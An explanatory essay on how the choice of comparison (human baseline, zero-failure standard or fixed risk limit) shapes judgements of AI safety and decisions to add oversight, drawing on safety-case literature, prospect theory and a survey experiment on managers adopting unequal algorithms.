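# Judging AI safety against the human status quo: reference points, framing experiments and the adoption of oversight

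## Safety cases, baselines and the question of what to compare AI with

Organisations are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems jobs that people used to do, from driving cars to checking whether other software is about to do something harmful. Before they do, someone has to judge whether the system is safe enough, and the answer depends a good deal on whether they compare it with the people who do the job now, an ideal system that never fails, or a fixed limit on risk. The same error rate can look like a clear improvement under one comparison and unacceptable under another. Research on *reference points*, the levels against which people count an outcome as a gain or a loss, suggests that the comparison can change what people choose as well as what they think. Seeing how badly the existing human process performs may make decision-makers readier to adopt a safer AI system, but it may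 also make them less willing to pay for further safeguards on it.

### What a safety case is

In many industries, the judgement rests on a *safety case*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a widely cited definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56: "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that aims to justify a system as acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The rationale is that a regulator can set the goal, but the company that builds or runs the system is better placed to work out how to meet it.

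*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, the arguments explain why the evidence supports that conclusion, and the scope sets the conditions under which it holds. The paper sketches a case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and offers as evidence capability tests and reports from outside specialists who have tried to make it misbehave. The scope allows for about a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write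 a new case. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe.

The developer writes the safety case, typically before a major decision such as a release. An independent party reviews it and passes it to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Probably few decision-makers will rerun the tests. They decide based on a claim about risk, often presented with a comparison.

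Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, and that there is little robust evidence of their effectiveness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on advanced AI treats a safety case as a justification for release, whereas engineers in other industries build one up from the first design until the system is retired.

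### Why "safe enough" needs a criterion

The word "safe" is part of the difficulty. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that dictionaries lean towards an absolute sense, in which a safe person is not at risk at all. Engineers mean something weaker, freedom from *unreasonable* risk. In automated driving they have little choice, because a car on open roads will meet situations its designers did not foresee, and a car cautious enough to rule out every accident would be of little use as transport. Some risk therefore remains, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

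An *acceptance criterion* is the test a safety case must pass for the system to count as safe enough. Without one, a developer can show that a system has become safer and still leave open whether it should be in use. A criterion also needs something to measure against. The automotive standard ISO 21448 lists several principles for accepting risk, and all of them require a benchmark, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Regulators usually set the criterion, but Buhl and colleagues note that developers sometimes select their own, in which case reviewers should assess the choice. This seems wise, since the developer choosing the comparison also wants approval.

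### Three comparisons

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of the people or human process now doing the job. Regulators of automated driving have used it most. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, requiring them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

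It matters a lot which human driver an automated vehicle is compared with. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) discusses an industry white paper that uses the term "positive risk balance" for a lower remaining risk in traffic, including fewer crashes than an *average* driver has. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is easier to beat than a competent and careful driver. But crash statistics do not single out competent and careful drivers, so that standard is partly an ideal, and only the average driver provides a measured baseline. A proposed amendment to the draft guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver.

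The *zero-failure standard* judges a system against an ideal one that never causes the harm in question. It appears in rules more often than one might expect. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft UN rules said the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The same draft also contained a weaker requirement, that the system be free from unreasonable risk, and set no numerical performance requirements.

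An *absolute risk limit* is a fixed ceiling that does not depend on how any other system performs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For advanced AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) mentions a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during deployment as a possible threshold.

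In practice, a human baseline can become something close to an absolute limit. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, as Nolte and colleagues report. A footnote to the regulation, on EUR-Lex, gives an indicative figure of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The figure comes from current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but it would stay the same if human drivers improved.

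A single system can also face different comparisons for different kinds of failure. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, which is a fixed target, but its false alarms must not exceed those of the current alert service, which average 52 per month.

### An invented example

A fictional example illustrates the differences. A company runs an AI agent that carries out tasks on its computers. Some of the agent's proposed actions are risky, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, and employees currently review each of these and approve or block it. Management is considering replacing these employees with an AI reviewer, possibly with a human audit in which staff recheck some of its decisions. The table shows how many of every 1,000 risky actions are harmful and get through.

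| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through, per 1,000 risky actions (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Human review (the existing process) | 40 |
| AI review | 10 |
| AI review plus a human audit | 5 |
| Zero-failure standard | 0 |

The example treats all harmful actions as equally bad, and it leaves out the cost of the audit and the harmless actions that each arrangement blocks by mistake.

Whether AI review passes depends on the standard it is compared with. It passes the human baseline because it lets through a quarter as many harmful actions as the employees do. It fails the zero-failure standard because it lets through ten. Under an absolute limit, the result depends on the limit the company sets. If the company tolerates at most eight harmful actions per 1,000, for example, AI review fails on its own but passes when combined with the audit.

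The human baseline is not always the easiest of these tests to pass. If the existing process is already very safe, a new system could stay below a fixed risk limit and still do worse than the people it replaces.

### Deployment and oversight are separate decisions

The company must decide whether to deploy the AI reviewer and whether to add, and later keep, *oversight* of it. Oversight means people or tools that check, approve, monitor or can stop what an AI system does. The AI reviewer itself oversees the agent, but the oversight decision in this example concerns the audit. The relevant figures are 40 and 10 for the first decision, and 10, 5 and the cost of the audit for the second.

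Debates about AI often treat the question of whether a system is "safe enough" to deploy as if it also settled how much checking the system needs. Safety engineers have reasons to separate these questions. Buhl and colleagues describe a common scheme that has a middle region between unacceptable and acceptable risk. A system in that region may operate, but its developer must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means putting in place every reasonable safeguard. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about residual risk, the risk that remains after developers have done what they can in the design. Whoever is responsible for that risk must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, and may stop when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. On this view, the AI's doing better than the employees justifies at most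 replacing them, and does not show that the remaining ten harmful actions are beyond reasonable prevention.

A comparison may even push the decisions to adopt the AI reviewer and to audit it in opposite directions. A manager who compares the AI's ten failures with the 40 under human review may be impressed and approve the AI reviewer, but for the same reason see little point in an audit that removes five more. A manager who compares the ten with zero may insist on the audit, but may also reject the AI reviewer because it makes mistakes, leaving the company with human review and its 40 failures. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but experiments are needed to test whether real decision-makers behave this way.

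### How a framing experiment works

In a *framing experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same thing and measure whether their judgements differ. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, for instance in their attitudes to technology, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the descriptions. The descriptions differ in only one feature. If one group read about a system that was both safer and cheaper than the other group's, researchers could not tell which feature had changed the ratings.

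In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 200 shoppers the same yoghurt, which is 10% fat. They toss a coin for each shopper to decide whether the label is "90% fat-free" or "10% fat". Each shopper then rates the taste from 0 to 10. Suppose the average rating is 7 with the first label and 6 with the second (these numbers are again invented).

Whether one point is a lot depends on how much shoppers differ among themselves. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures this spread. It is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's rating and the average of the group. If the SD is 2 points in both groups, the effect of the label is

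(7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5 SD.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average shopper in the "fat-free" group rates the yoghurt higher than about 69% of the other group do. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Measuring effects in SDs allows comparisons between studies with different rating scales. But the same one-point difference would count as a full SD among shoppers whose ratings varied half as much, and researchers cannot tell from a shift in average ratings how many people would buy a different yoghurt.

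The two labels in the yoghurt study state the same fact, so a shopper has no good reason to respond to them differently. But in an experiment on AI and its human baseline, telling a manager that human review lets 40 harmful actions through may add a relevant fact. If the manager then thinks better of the AI reviewer, that could be a sensible use of new information. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would have to give every group all the figures and vary only which one they present as the point of comparison.

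## How a reference point changes the value of the same outcome

The main theory of reference points is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Economists had mostly assumed that people judge a choice by where it leaves them overall, such as their total wealth. In the invented example, the AI reviewer lets through ten harmful actions per 1,000, which is 30 fewer than the employees and ten more than a perfect reviewer. Prospect theory can be used to calculate how good that result looks compared with each.

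### The value function

The formula comes from a later version of the theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. If x is the gain or loss relative to the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x<sup>0.88</sup> for a gain, and

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)<sup>0.88</sup> for a loss.

The number 2.25 measures *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100. The exponent 0.88 produces *diminishing sensitivity*: each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. A gain of $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. Because 0.88 is close to 1, diminishing sensitivity is mild here, and most of the effect comes from loss aversion.

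Both numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. In some questions, the students gave the smallest prize for which they would accept a coin toss that could lose them a given sum. When the possible loss was $100, the median answer was $202. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each student's choices and reported the medians. The stakes were imaginary, and every student received a flat $25.

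### Valuing the AI reviewer and the audit

In the review example, x is the number of harmful actions per 1,000 by which an arrangement does better or worse than the reference point. This assumes that managers feel about harmful actions roughly as the students felt about dollars. That assumption may well be wrong, but the example shows what the theory implies.

A manager who judges AI review against the human baseline of 40 harmful actions sees a gain of 30, with a value of 30<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 20. The audit raises the gain to 35 and the value by 2.9. A manager who judges AI review against the zero-failure standard sees a loss of ten, with a value of about −17. The audit halves the loss and raises the value by 7.8. Preventing the same five harmful actions is therefore worth about 2.7 times as much to the second manager as to the first.

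The table adds the absolute limit of eight harmful actions per 1,000 from the earlier example.

| Reference point | Human review (40) | AI review (10) | AI review plus audit (5) | Value the audit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (40) | 0 | +19.9 | +22.8 | 2.9 |
| Absolute risk limit (8) | −47.5 | −4.1 | +2.6 | 6.8 |
| Zero-failure standard (0) | −57.8 | −17.1 | −9.3 | 7.8 |

The scores have no unit, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. If the cost of the audit were equivalent to five points on this scale, management would pay for the audit when using zero as the reference point, but not when using the human baseline.

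The ratio of 2.7 is the product of 2.25 for loss aversion and about 1.2 for diminishing sensitivity. Changing the units, for example by counting harmful actions per million instead of per thousand, would multiply every score by the same amount and leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio depends heavily on the figure for loss aversion, which later researchers have revised downwards.

### What rejecting the AI reviewer costs

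Applying the zero-failure standard to both AI and human review makes the case for replacing the employees look stronger than the human baseline does. AI review scores +20 against the human baseline and −17 against zero failures. But a manager who turns down the AI reviewer still has the employees, who let 40 harmful actions through and score about −58 against zero failures. AI review therefore leads by 41 points under the zero-failure standard, about twice its 20-point lead under the human baseline.

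As long as the outcomes are certain, the arrangement with the fewest failures scores highest from any reference point, because the value function always rises as outcomes improve. Changing the reference point changes only the gaps between the arrangements' scores, which matter when management has to weigh an improvement against its cost.

The zero-failure standard is misleading when a manager applies it to the AI but not to the alternative. A manager who thinks of rejection as a way to avoid AI failures may score it at 0, which makes −17 look like a reason to reject the AI, even though rejection means 40 harmful actions. Publishing the human figure next to the AI figure would correct this error, and management could still aim for zero.

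### Uncertain results and rare disasters

So far the managers have known exactly how each arrangement performs. When they do not, prospect theory has people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which differs from its probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weight of a probability p as

w(p) = p<sup>γ</sup> / (p<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>,

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%, and a 95% chance a weight of about 85%. People thus overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

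The human baseline helps an AI system whose advantage is well established, but it may hurt one that could turn out worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the AI reviewer has an even chance of letting through either 10 or 60 harmful actions per 1,000. Its average of 35 is better than the employees' 40. But measured from the human baseline, the manager faces a possible gain of 30 and a possible loss of 20, and the loss weighs more. The gamble scores about −6, against 0 for keeping the employees, so the manager would keep them. Measured from zero failures, the gamble scores about −47 and the employees −58, so the manager would choose the AI.

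The weights also make it attractive to eliminate a risk completely. Cutting the probability of a loss from 50% to 45% lowers its weight by about three percentage points, while cutting it from 5% to zero lowers the weight by 11. The promise of zero failures therefore has an appeal separate from loss aversion.

Professionals favor certainty too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's stock market that would pay $25,000, nothing or $75,000. Most (68%) took the certain sum. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the market rose little or fell. Because this changed both options equally, a consistent person would have made the same choice again. But neither option was now certain, and 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. Just over half of the managers switched from the certain sum to the chance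 of $75,000.

The theory is less helpful for rare disasters. The formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the safety case for the imaginary language model concerned a chance of one in ten million per year. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. A board could therefore pay a great deal to remove a tiny chance of catastrophe, or it could treat that chance as zero and see no reason for the safeguard. The formula doesn't predict which will happen, so the calculation for the audit, which concerns frequent failures, should not be applied to catastrophes.

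### Where reference points come from

Researchers need to specify a reference point before they can use the value function to make predictions, and they disagree about what determines it. If they could choose any reference point after seeing how people behaved, they could explain almost any behaviour.

Kahneman and Tversky mostly used the status quo as the reference point. For a company that replaces its own reviewers with AI, the status quo would be the employees' 40 harmful actions. After the AI reviewer has run for about a year, the status quo may be ten, and an audit would then be a gain of five, worth 4.1 points instead of 2.9. If a company releases an entirely new kind of product, there were no failures of that product before, so any harm it causes is a loss relative to the status quo, much as under the zero-failure standard.

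The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2006 that the reference point is what people recently expected to happen. In their model, people compare an outcome with each outcome they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought it was. If the AI company's engineers had predicted three harmful actions per 1,000, a result of ten would be a loss, even though it is far below the employees' rate. If they had predicted 20, it would be a gain. If they had thought five and 20 equally likely, ten would be a loss compared with five and a gain compared with 20. This suggests that companies used to rapid progress may be less impressed when an AI beats a human baseline, because they expected it to.

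Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) tested the expectations model in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, with 1,524 people in two experiments. In one, 500 people in San Diego decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents per line, and otherwise would receive a fixed sum however much they had done. The fixed sum was likely to be $20 in the "high" condition and nothing in the "low" condition. The pay for an extra line was the same in both conditions, so a worker who compares earnings with the status quo should do the same amount of work in each. But a loss-averse worker who half expects $20 will see small earnings as a loss and work more to avoid it. Participants chose to do about 26% more work in the high condition.

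The other experiment gave each of 1,024 people in Bonn an object, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and let them swap it for another. Some knew there was a 50% chance that the researchers would swap it whatever they chose. Under the expectations model, this should make loss-averse people more willing to swap, because trying to keep the object leaves them unsure which one they will end up with. On average, the chance of a forced swap made no difference. But the researchers had measured each person's loss aversion beforehand with a different pair of objects, and the more loss-averse people did become more willing to swap. People who weighed gains more than losses became less willing, which hid the effect in the average.

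In both experiments, expectations explained only part of what people did. In the transcription task, for example, people who weighed gains more were predicted to work less in the high condition, but on average they worked slightly more. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that attention, the status quo and other influences may also matter.

Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999) that a goal can also serve as a reference point, dividing outcomes into successes and failures that people value like gains and losses. Suppose the AI company aims for at most eight harmful actions per 1,000. AI review alone misses this target, but adding the audit beats it. The audit is then worth 6.8 points, while eliminating the remaining five harmful actions would add only 3.6. A goal may therefore motivate a company to add safeguards until it meets the goal, but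 much less after that.

A company may have more than one reference point. *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* (Higgins and Liberman, 2018) suggests that people may use several at once, and that the status quo is not necessarily neutral. If the board compares a test result with the employees' 40 failures while the engineers compare it with their forecast of three, they could disagree about whether it is good news. A presentation that shows only the human baseline may draw attention to that comparison without removing the others.

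### How well the theory has held up

The 1979 experiments were small, with between 64 and 141 people answering each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and the pooled answers matched the original results on 16 of them. Kahneman and Tversky had also compared 13 pairs of questions to show where people depart from standard economic theory, and 12 of these comparisons replicated. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

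The weakest result concerned the *reflection effect*, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and take it with losses. One of the comparisons testing it replicated in only 16% of the countries, apparently because participants had no clear preference in either case. The comparison testing how people perceive magnitudes, which bears on diminishing sensitivity, replicated in every country. Most of the audit calculation depends on loss aversion, and Ruggeri and colleagues caution that their replication does not settle the criticisms of it.

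The best summary of research on loss aversion is a *meta-analysis*, a statistical study that combines the results of many others. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In an earlier version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) say that 2.25 seems a bit too high, although economists still use it in simulations. The median estimate in the collection was lower, at 1.69, because a few very large estimates pull up the average. Unpublished papers reported somewhat lower figures than published ones, which could mean that journals favour strong results, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

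Brown and colleagues discuss narrower meta-analyses that found lower loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) estimated it at between 1.49 and 1.73 in studies of how consumers choose brands. Walasek and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed raw data from experiments with gambles, using the same model for all of them, and got 1.31. Their result rests on only 19 estimates, but it avoids mixing different ways of calculating loss aversion. The table shows how much each figure changes the value of the audit.

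| Source of the estimate | Loss aversion | Value of the audit from zero failures, relative to its value from the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 2.7 times |
| Brown and colleagues, average | 1.955 | 2.3 times |
| Brown and colleagues, median | 1.69 | 2.0 times |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | 1.6 times |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 1.2 times |

The effect thus has the same direction in every estimate, but its size varies. A difference of 2.3 times could easily decide whether a company pays for an audit, while other considerations would probably outweigh a difference of 1.2 times.

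Some researchers think the last row is closest to the truth. Gal and Rucker (2017) argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite contrary evidence, and that the relative impact of losses and gains depends on the context. In the Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal wrote that people have no general bias towards avoiding losses. He noted that price increases do not affect consumers more than price cuts do, and that warning people about what they will lose is no more persuasive than promising what they will gain. The point about persuasion matters here because a description of an AI system's failures is closer to a persuasive message than to a coin toss.

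In their reply, *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) called the conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. They accepted that loss aversion is less universal than many people think, but pointed out that people turn down risky bets that are very favourable on average. Higgins and Liberman also agreed that the evidence for loss aversion is weaker than its reputation suggests, but defended the broader idea that reference points make people more sensitive to changes. On that view, the baseline would still matter, but losses would not reliably weigh twice as much as gains.

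The experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues may explain some of the disagreement. About three-quarters of their participants, who came from university laboratories, were loss-averse, and about a quarter were "gain-seeking", meaning that they gave more weight to gains than to losses. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also cite Chapman and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 59% of people in the general population were gain-seeking. That finding is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, in which studies of the general population tended to report more loss aversion than studies of students. It seems too early to say which group business managers resemble.

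The prediction about the audit reverses for a manager who gives losses less than about 0.84 times the weight of gains. To that manager, the audit is worth more when judged from the human baseline than from zero failures. Because opposite responses can cancel out, an experiment that reports only averages could find little effect of the baseline even if most individuals respond strongly to it.

Among the San Diego participants, loss aversion in choices between money gambles had a correlation of only 0.09 with loss aversion in choices about work, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Loss aversion in the gambles also did not predict who would respond to a change in expectations. If people's attitudes to losses differ this much between betting and transcribing Greek, testing managers with gambles would be a weak guide to how they will judge an AI system's mistakes.

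## The experiment that showed managers the status quo

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked roughly 1,000 American adults with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm that produced unequal results for men and women or for different racial groups. Participants who were told that the existing human process was even more unequal were much more willing to adopt the algorithm than those who weren't told this. A promise to make the algorithm fairer raised support less than this comparison did.

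### Two decisions about unequal software

In January 2020, the researchers ran two survey studies with about 500 people each, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Every participant read two short business cases in random order.

In the hiring case, the participant is an executive at a large technology company that receives too many job applications for recruiters to read carefully. A team has developed software that scores the applications, using the company's records of past hiring and job performance. The software predicts very accurately who will succeed, but 71% of the people it recommends for technical jobs are men. In the lending case, the participant is an executive at a large bank, and the software scores loan applications from small businesses. It sets interest rates about 0.032 percentage points higher for Latino and African American borrowers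 than for white borrowers. The researchers took the sizes of both gaps from earlier studies of hiring and lending.

A random third of participants then saw the corresponding gap in the existing process, which was larger. Another third could click to see it, and the rest were not told about it. Participants rated how positive the technology's impact was and how strongly they recommended the algorithm over the existing process. They also rated how likely a fairness complaint was to end in a lawsuit or bad publicity, and how damaging that would be. They then imagined that the team would spend six months trying to address the fairness issues, and answered the same questions again.

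The six months of fairness work correspond roughly to the audit in the invented example of the AI reviewer, except that the work is a single round of improvement and an audit continues for as long as the system runs. Participants also gave up nothing to get the fairness work, and the researchers did not ask how much expense or delay they would accept for it.

The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody suffered from a bad one. About half of the participants in Study 1 and 40% in Study 2 said they made, or might make, such decisions at work. Their recommendations were similar to everyone else's.

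### The effect on adoption

The table shows how answers differed between participants who saw the human figures and those who did not, before any promise of fairness work. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), with the *standard error* (SE) in brackets. The SE measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The true value usually lies within about two SEs of the estimate.

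| Answer | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impact of the technology | +0.52 (0.10) | +0.35 (0.09) |
| Strength of recommendation to adopt | +0.65 (0.10) | +0.55 (0.09) |
| Chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity | −0.43 (0.10) | −0.21 (0.09) |
| Damage if that happened | −0.44 (0.10) | −0.16 (0.09) |

Seeing the human figures in Study 1 had a fairly large effect on recommendations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average participant who saw the figures recommended the algorithm more strongly than about 74% of those who did not. The plausible size of the effect ranges from about 0.45 to 0.85 standard deviations.

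Participants who clicked to see the human figures responded almost exactly like those who saw them automatically, with recommendations 0.63 SD higher in Study 1 and 0.57 SD higher in Study 2. But because they chose to click, they may have differed from the others in curiosity or attitude to AI. This also affects the results in the table, because the comparison group combines people who had no chance to see the human figures with people who declined to click. If opponents of AI were less likely to click, they would have lowered the comparison group's average and made the human figures look more persuasive than they were. The comparison would avoid this problem if it included only participants who saw the figures automatically and those who had no chance to see them.

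In every case, the algorithm was less unequal than the people it would replace, so the experiment measures only the effect of a favourable comparison. It cannot show how strongly managers would turn against an algorithm if the human process were fairer than the algorithm, although loss aversion suggests they might react more strongly than they did to the favourable comparison.

Black participants rated the technology's impact 0.25 SD lower than white participants did in Study 1 (SE 0.14) and 0.55 SD lower in Study 2 (SE 0.11). There were only a few dozen Black participants, so these estimates are rough. Still, the people an unfair system would harm may judge it more harshly than the managers who decide whether to use it.

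### Arguments for and against the comparison

Study 1 also tested whether an argument could change people's minds. Before answering questions about their second case, a third of participants read an opinion article critical of AI, a third read one that compared AI with human decision-makers, and a third read neither.

In the critical article, *A.I. Bias Isn’t the Problem. Our Society Is*, Salkever and Wadhwa (2019) argued that AI trained on past data will reproduce society's prejudices. For example, a crime-prediction algorithm that ignores race could still use neighbourhood or schooling as a substitute for it. They accepted that people have deep-seated biases too, but thought only people could detect them. They wanted society to "press pause" on using AI for decisions that require judgement.

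In the comparative article, *Want Less-Biased Decisions?*, Miller (2018) complained that critics of algorithms rarely ask how well organisations would do without them. Miller accepted that algorithms are biased, but cited research in which the people they replaced were worse. Miller saw no harm in keeping the current process if an algorithm proved unacceptably biased by comparison.

Reading Miller raised recommendations by 0.19 SD (SE 0.11), and reading Salkever and Wadhwa's critical article lowered them by 0.28 SD (SE 0.11). The increase could be due to chance, since it is less than two SEs from zero. The evidence for the decrease is stronger, and the 0.47 SD difference between the two articles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

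The critical article also raised the expected chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity by 0.19 SD (SE 0.11). Cowgill and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why people rejected the algorithm. They point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that returns to human review may reduce its legal risk without treating anyone more fairly.

These effects are hard to attribute to the comparison alone because the articles differ in many other ways. Miller described five pieces of research, while Salkever and Wadhwa relied mostly on general argument and also discussed YouTube's recommendations. One of Miller's examples was Cowgill's own study of a hiring algorithm, the source of the gap in the hiring case, so Miller's readers received evidence about a similar decision as well as advice to compare. A better test would use two versions of one article that differ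 only in whether they compare the algorithm with people or with perfect fairness.

The articles may also have changed whether people looked for the human figures. Some analyses suggest that readers of the critical article were less interested in them. Cowgill and colleagues used the articles to estimate the effect of seeing the figures, at 0.69 or 1.2 standard deviations depending on the article. But this method assumes that an article affects recommendations only by changing whether people see the figures. That assumption is doubtful, as the researchers acknowledge, because both articles were written to persuade.

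In Study 2, participants read an expert's report instead of an article. The report was either favourable or critical, and came in a plain version by a sociologist or a version with mathematical notation by a physicist. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that the mathematical version was more persuasive, whether the report was favourable or critical. But the figures they cite come from a question that made participants choose between the algorithm and the existing process. On the recommendation scale, the mathematics had no detectable effect.

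The answers to that yes-or-no question look wrong. In the overall analysis of both studies, the promised fairness work has exactly zero effect on them. In Study 1, each article's effect also reverses direction after the promise but stays the same size. A coding error seems more likely than such symmetry in real answers, so all the recommendation figures given here come from the rating scale.

### Why the promised improvement mattered less

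The finding most relevant to oversight is about the six months of fairness work. The table shows how far the average recommendation was, in standard deviations, from that of participants in the same study who had not seen the human figures and had not yet heard the promise.

| Participants | Before the promise | After the promise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, had not seen the human figures | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
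| Study 1, saw the human figures | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Study 2, had not seen the human figures | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Study 2, saw the human figures | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

When participants had seen how people performed, the promise raised recommendations less than half as much in Study 1, and half as much in Study 2, as when they had not. The two increases differed by 0.26 SD in Study 1 (SE 0.06) and 0.16 SD in Study 2 (SE 0.06), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The public plan that the researchers registered on the day of the survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Rhetoric* (2020), does not mention the fairness work, so they may not have predicted this result. But the result is more credible because it appeared in two separate groups of people.

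Prospect theory is one possible explanation. Participants who have not seen the human figures may compare the algorithm with perfect equality, and so see fairness work as reducing a loss. Participants who have seen them may already see the algorithm as a gain, and diminishing sensitivity makes a further gain worth less to them. In the invented example, the audit was worth 2.7 times as much when judged from zero failures as from the human baseline. The corresponding ratio is about 2.4 in Study 1 and 2.0 in Study 2.

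The resemblance is not strong evidence for the theory. The uncertainty in Study 1 alone allows ratios from about 1.4 to 7, and the theory's prediction depends on the size of the human gap, which the paper does not report. In the invented example, diminishing sensitivity alone produced a ratio of only 1.2. Unless its effect is much larger in these cases, loss aversion would have to produce most of the difference.

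But a manager with no such psychological tendencies might give the same answers. The question was how strongly to recommend the algorithm over the existing process. Suppose a manager knows that 71% of the algorithm's recommendations are men, but not whether the recruiters' figure is 65% or 80%. Fairness work that brings the algorithm down to 64% would settle the matter in its favour. If the manager already knows that the recruiters' figure is 80%, the algorithm is fairer even without the work. The work is just as useful to the women who apply, but it has less effect on which option is better. (Only the 71% comes from the experiment.)

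Participants who saw the human figures might also have concluded that there was less left to fix. Judging by their answers about lawsuits, this is at most part of the explanation. In Study 1, the promise lowered the expected chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity by 0.70 SD among participants who had not seen the figures and by 0.51 SD among those who had. This effect was about a quarter smaller for those who had seen the figures, while the effect on recommendations was more than half smaller. It seems that most participants still expected the work to help, but no longer needed it as a reason to adopt the algorithm.

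The answer scale may also have contributed. Someone who already chose "strongly recommend" could not go any higher after the promise. Such a *ceiling* would make the fairness work look less valuable among people who started with a favourable opinion, whatever their reason. Study 2 contains some evidence of this. The favourable expert report raised recommendations by 1.1 SD compared with the critical one (SE 0.14), and among readers of the favourable report's plain version, the promise had almost no effect. But it could also be that these readers believed the expert and saw little to fix.

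If a ceiling were the whole explanation, the promise should have had more effect on readers of Salkever and Wadhwa, who started lower and so had more room to move up. It had almost the same effect on them as on people who read no article (a difference of 0.01 SD, SE 0.06). But the article had lowered recommendations by only 0.28 SD, so any difference in the promise's effect may have been too small to detect. The simplest check would be to count how many participants had already chosen the top of the scale before they heard the promise.

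The wording of the question seems the most likely main reason, although the data do not rule out the others. If so, the experiment shows that safeguards do less to persuade managers who see a human baseline to adopt the system, but not that these managers no longer care about safeguards.

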